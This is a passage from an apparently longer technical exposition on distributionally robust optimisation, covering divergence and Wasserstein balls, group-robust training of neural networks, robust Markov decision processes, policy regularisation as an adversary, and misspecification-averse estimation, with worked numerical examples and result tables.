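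At a radius of zero, this method averages over the sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that once the radius is at least the largest distance between any two scenarios, the method becomes classical robust optimisation, which evaluates each plan by its worst scenario. In the numerical tests of *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), the worst-case distributions from the Wasserstein ball looked more realistic than those from a divergence ball.

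To use a Wasserstein ball, the engineer must know what happens at 35 degrees, where she ran no trials, whereas a divergence ball requires only the recorded results. She may also need far more data. According to Duchi and colleagues, the error bound in the general guarantees available for Wasserstein balls in 2016 shrank only as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of uncertain quantities. With ten quantities, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with four times as much for a divergence ball, though the rate for divergence balls comes from large-sample theory.

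### Classifiers that gain nothing from robustness

A classifier sorts cases into categories, and its user usually cares about the share it gets wrong. Hu and colleagues proved that a divergence ball is almost useless for choosing a classifier by this measure. Each case is either right or wrong, so the opponent does best by adding weight to the wrong ones, and the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. Within 0.5 nats of the sample, the worst case is about 50% for a classifier with 10% errors and about 66% for one with 20% errors. The ranking never reverses, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the original distribution is also the most robust.

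The error rate is hard to minimise directly, so developers train on a smoother loss, but this doesn't fix the problem with robust training. For classification into two categories, Hu and colleagues show that robust training on such a loss is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives outliers more influence.

One proposal is to restrict the opponent. The user divides the data into groups, and the opponent may change the share of each group but not the cases within it. This method was tested on eight data sets with linear classifiers, a radius of 0.5 nats and 50 random splits of the data. When the groups were the categories being predicted, it had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training on seven of the eight. On a set of letters, it lowered that error from 36.6% to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. With an unrestricted opponent within the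 same radius, the worst-case error was 34.7%.

The restricted method had an advantage in this comparison because the test used the same groups and radius as its training. The experiment shows that the protection extends to new cases, but a user who chose the wrong groups could end up with the higher ordinary error and little protection.

### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to neural networks, with no limit on how far the group shares can move. The worst case is then the group with the highest average loss. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Most water birds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show them on land, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird.

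At first the method did little. Large networks can classify every training example correctly, so the average loss and the worst group's loss both fall almost to zero, and the opponent gains little by putting more weight on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces sorted by hair colour, ordinary and worst-group training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test data, because the networks had learned the small groups' training examples without learning to handle new ones.

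Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by either strongly penalizing large weights or ending training early. The next table gives their results after tuning each method. For the third column, they sampled every group equally often during training. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal group shares | Worst group, worst-group training | Average, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training |
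|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, most of the gain comes from sampling the groups equally often, which does not require an opponent. On MultiNLI, equal sampling slightly reduced performance on the worst group. The networks were ResNet50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, so the gains may differ in size on newer models.

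One refinement by Sagawa and colleagues allows for both real change and sampling error, the two aims that need different radii. The opponent's freedom to change the group shares represents real change and doesn't shrink as the data grow. To allow for sampling error, which is largest in the smallest groups, they add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant they tune. On Waterbirds with a strong weight penalty, this addition raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

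They also ask whether a fixed set of weights could replace the opponent. One always can if the loss is convex, for the same reason that a pessimistic Bayesian can choose the same plan as a robust agent when the agent can mix plans. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this result doesn't cover them. In a small nonconvex example with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

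### Robust Markov decision processes

When an agent learns to act in a simulator, the baseline for each state and action is the simulator's probabilities for the next state. In a Markov decision process, these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve a Markov decision process robustly when each baseline has its own set of alternatives, which makes the full set rectangular. If each set is a relative entropy ball, the opponent's problem at each state and action reduces to finding the single θ that links the constraint criterion to the multiplier criterion, so the robust solution takes only moderately more computation than the ordinary one.

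A rectangular set can need much more data than a single bound on the total cost. Suppose a job has 100 stages, and the agent estimates the average cost of each from 20 runs with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error for each stage is 0.22. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and a 95% allowance for error in the total is 3.7. A rectangular set with a 95% bound at every stage allows all the errors to be unfavourable at once, which raises the allowance to 36.8. The agent would need 2,000 runs per stage to bring it back to 3.7. If she also wants 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold at once, the allowance at 20 runs doubles to about 74.

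This pessimism is excessive for sampling error but may be reasonable for a real change, such as cold weather that slows every stage, because the errors then don't cancel.

### A penalty on the agent is not a penalty on the opponent

Many methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, also use relative entropy. It is easy to confuse them with Hansen and Sargent's criterion. A policy π gives the probability of each action, and the agent maximises

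E_π[r] − τR(π||π₀),

where r is the reward, π₀ is a reference policy and τ is the penalty per nat. The penalty here keeps the agent close to a familiar way of acting. Hansen and Sargent's penalty keeps the imagined opponent close to a familiar model of the world, and leaves the agent free to choose any plan.

Suppose the reference policy picks plans A and B equally often, their rewards are their baseline values of 90 and 80, and τ = 10. The best policy shifts probability from the reference towards the higher reward and picks A with probability 0.73. If a sure 90 replaced plan A, the policy would be the same, because the penalty does not depend on the risk in plan A's payoff. By contrast, a multiplier agent with θ = 100 would value the sure 90 at 90 and plan A at 84.1.

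The policy penalty does give a different kind of robustness, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, explain. It protects the agent against certain errors in the rewards. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which an opponent lowers the reward of action a, with a negative number for an increase. The agent's expected reward is at least as high as the penalised score she started with whenever

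Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

In the example, this score is 86.2. The worst permitted change lowers A's reward by 3.8 and raises B's by 6.2, so both become 86.2 and the agent no longer cares which she picks.

The condition means that the opponent can't lower one reward without raising another, and he can lower A's by at most 6.9, however much he raises B's. If the baseline is wrong and the process fails with probability 0.3, A's reward falls to 70 while B's stays at 80, which the condition doesn't allow. The policy then earns 72.7, below the supposed floor of 86.2.

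A cautious reference policy can still protect against a wrong model, but that protection comes from whoever chose the reference. If the reference picks B 99% of the time, the agent picks A only 2.7% of the time and loses little when the process turns out to be unreliable.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with an agent that crosses a grid to collect a reward of 5 and loses 1 whenever it steps in water. Next to the goal, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger reward changes but lowers the guaranteed score. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that the result matters most when the rewards are estimates, such as those a system learns from human preferences. An agent who doubts both her rewards and her model of the world could use both penalties.

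### Choosing an estimator under doubt

A researcher estimating a quantity, such as the effect of a medicine, faces a related problem, because her data may not come from the distribution that her model implies. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) applies the constraint and multiplier criteria to her choice of estimator, the rule that turns data into a reported number. The opponent distorts the distribution of the data but does not change the meaning of the quantity she is estimating.

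Their first result is that the usual maximum likelihood estimator remains the best choice in large samples if her loss is squared error and the opponent's entropy penalty is λ per nat. Her doubt raises the loss she should expect but doesn't change her estimate. With normal errors, the worst-case loss net of the penalty is infinite if λ is at most twice the estimator's variance under the model, as it was for other quadratic losses. At any higher λ, it rises with that variance, so the estimator with the lowest variance is also the most robust.

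This changes if she trusts one part of the data more than the rest. Suppose two teams of equal size each measured the effect, and she is sure that only the first followed the protocol. Under a pure constraint criterion, she could require the first team's data to follow the model and allow anything from the second, even invented results. Andrews and colleagues combine the constraint with an entropy penalty, so that large departures by the second team count for less, and they give axioms for the combination. Under the main axiom, she prefers an uncertain loss to a sure one exactly when she can split both into two parts such that a constraint agent would accept the first part and a multiplier agent would accept the second.

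In the table, the best estimate under their formulas is a mixture of the first team's estimate and the pooled one. She trusts the whole distribution of the first team's average. The pooled estimate has a variance of 1 under the model, and the first team's has 2.

| λ | Weight on the first team's estimate | Worst-case loss, net of penalty |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.08 |
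| 4 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| near zero | 1 | 2.00 |

Economists who doubt a model often estimate it using only the features of the data they trust. On this criterion, they should do so only if their doubt is extreme. With moderate doubt, the second team's data are still worth using.

The criterion mainly protects against errors of about the same size as sampling noise. Andrews and colleagues note that, because relative entropy adds up over independent observations, the errors that matter at a fixed λ tend to shrink as the sample grows, much like Duchi and colleagues' radius. If every measurement reads 0.2 standard deviations too high, the data lie 2 nats from the model after 100 measurements and 200 nats after 10,000. A researcher who fears such a lasting bias needs a constraint that explicitly allows for it.

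She may also not know her λ, so Andrews and colleagues looked for estimators that do fairly well at every λ. One starts from the pooled estimate and moves further towards the trusted one the more the two disagree, so the data partly determine how much she doubts the model. When the trusted estimate has twice the variance of the pooled one, the worst-case loss of such a rule can be about 50% higher than that of the best estimator for her true λ. Much more flexible rules did hardly any better.
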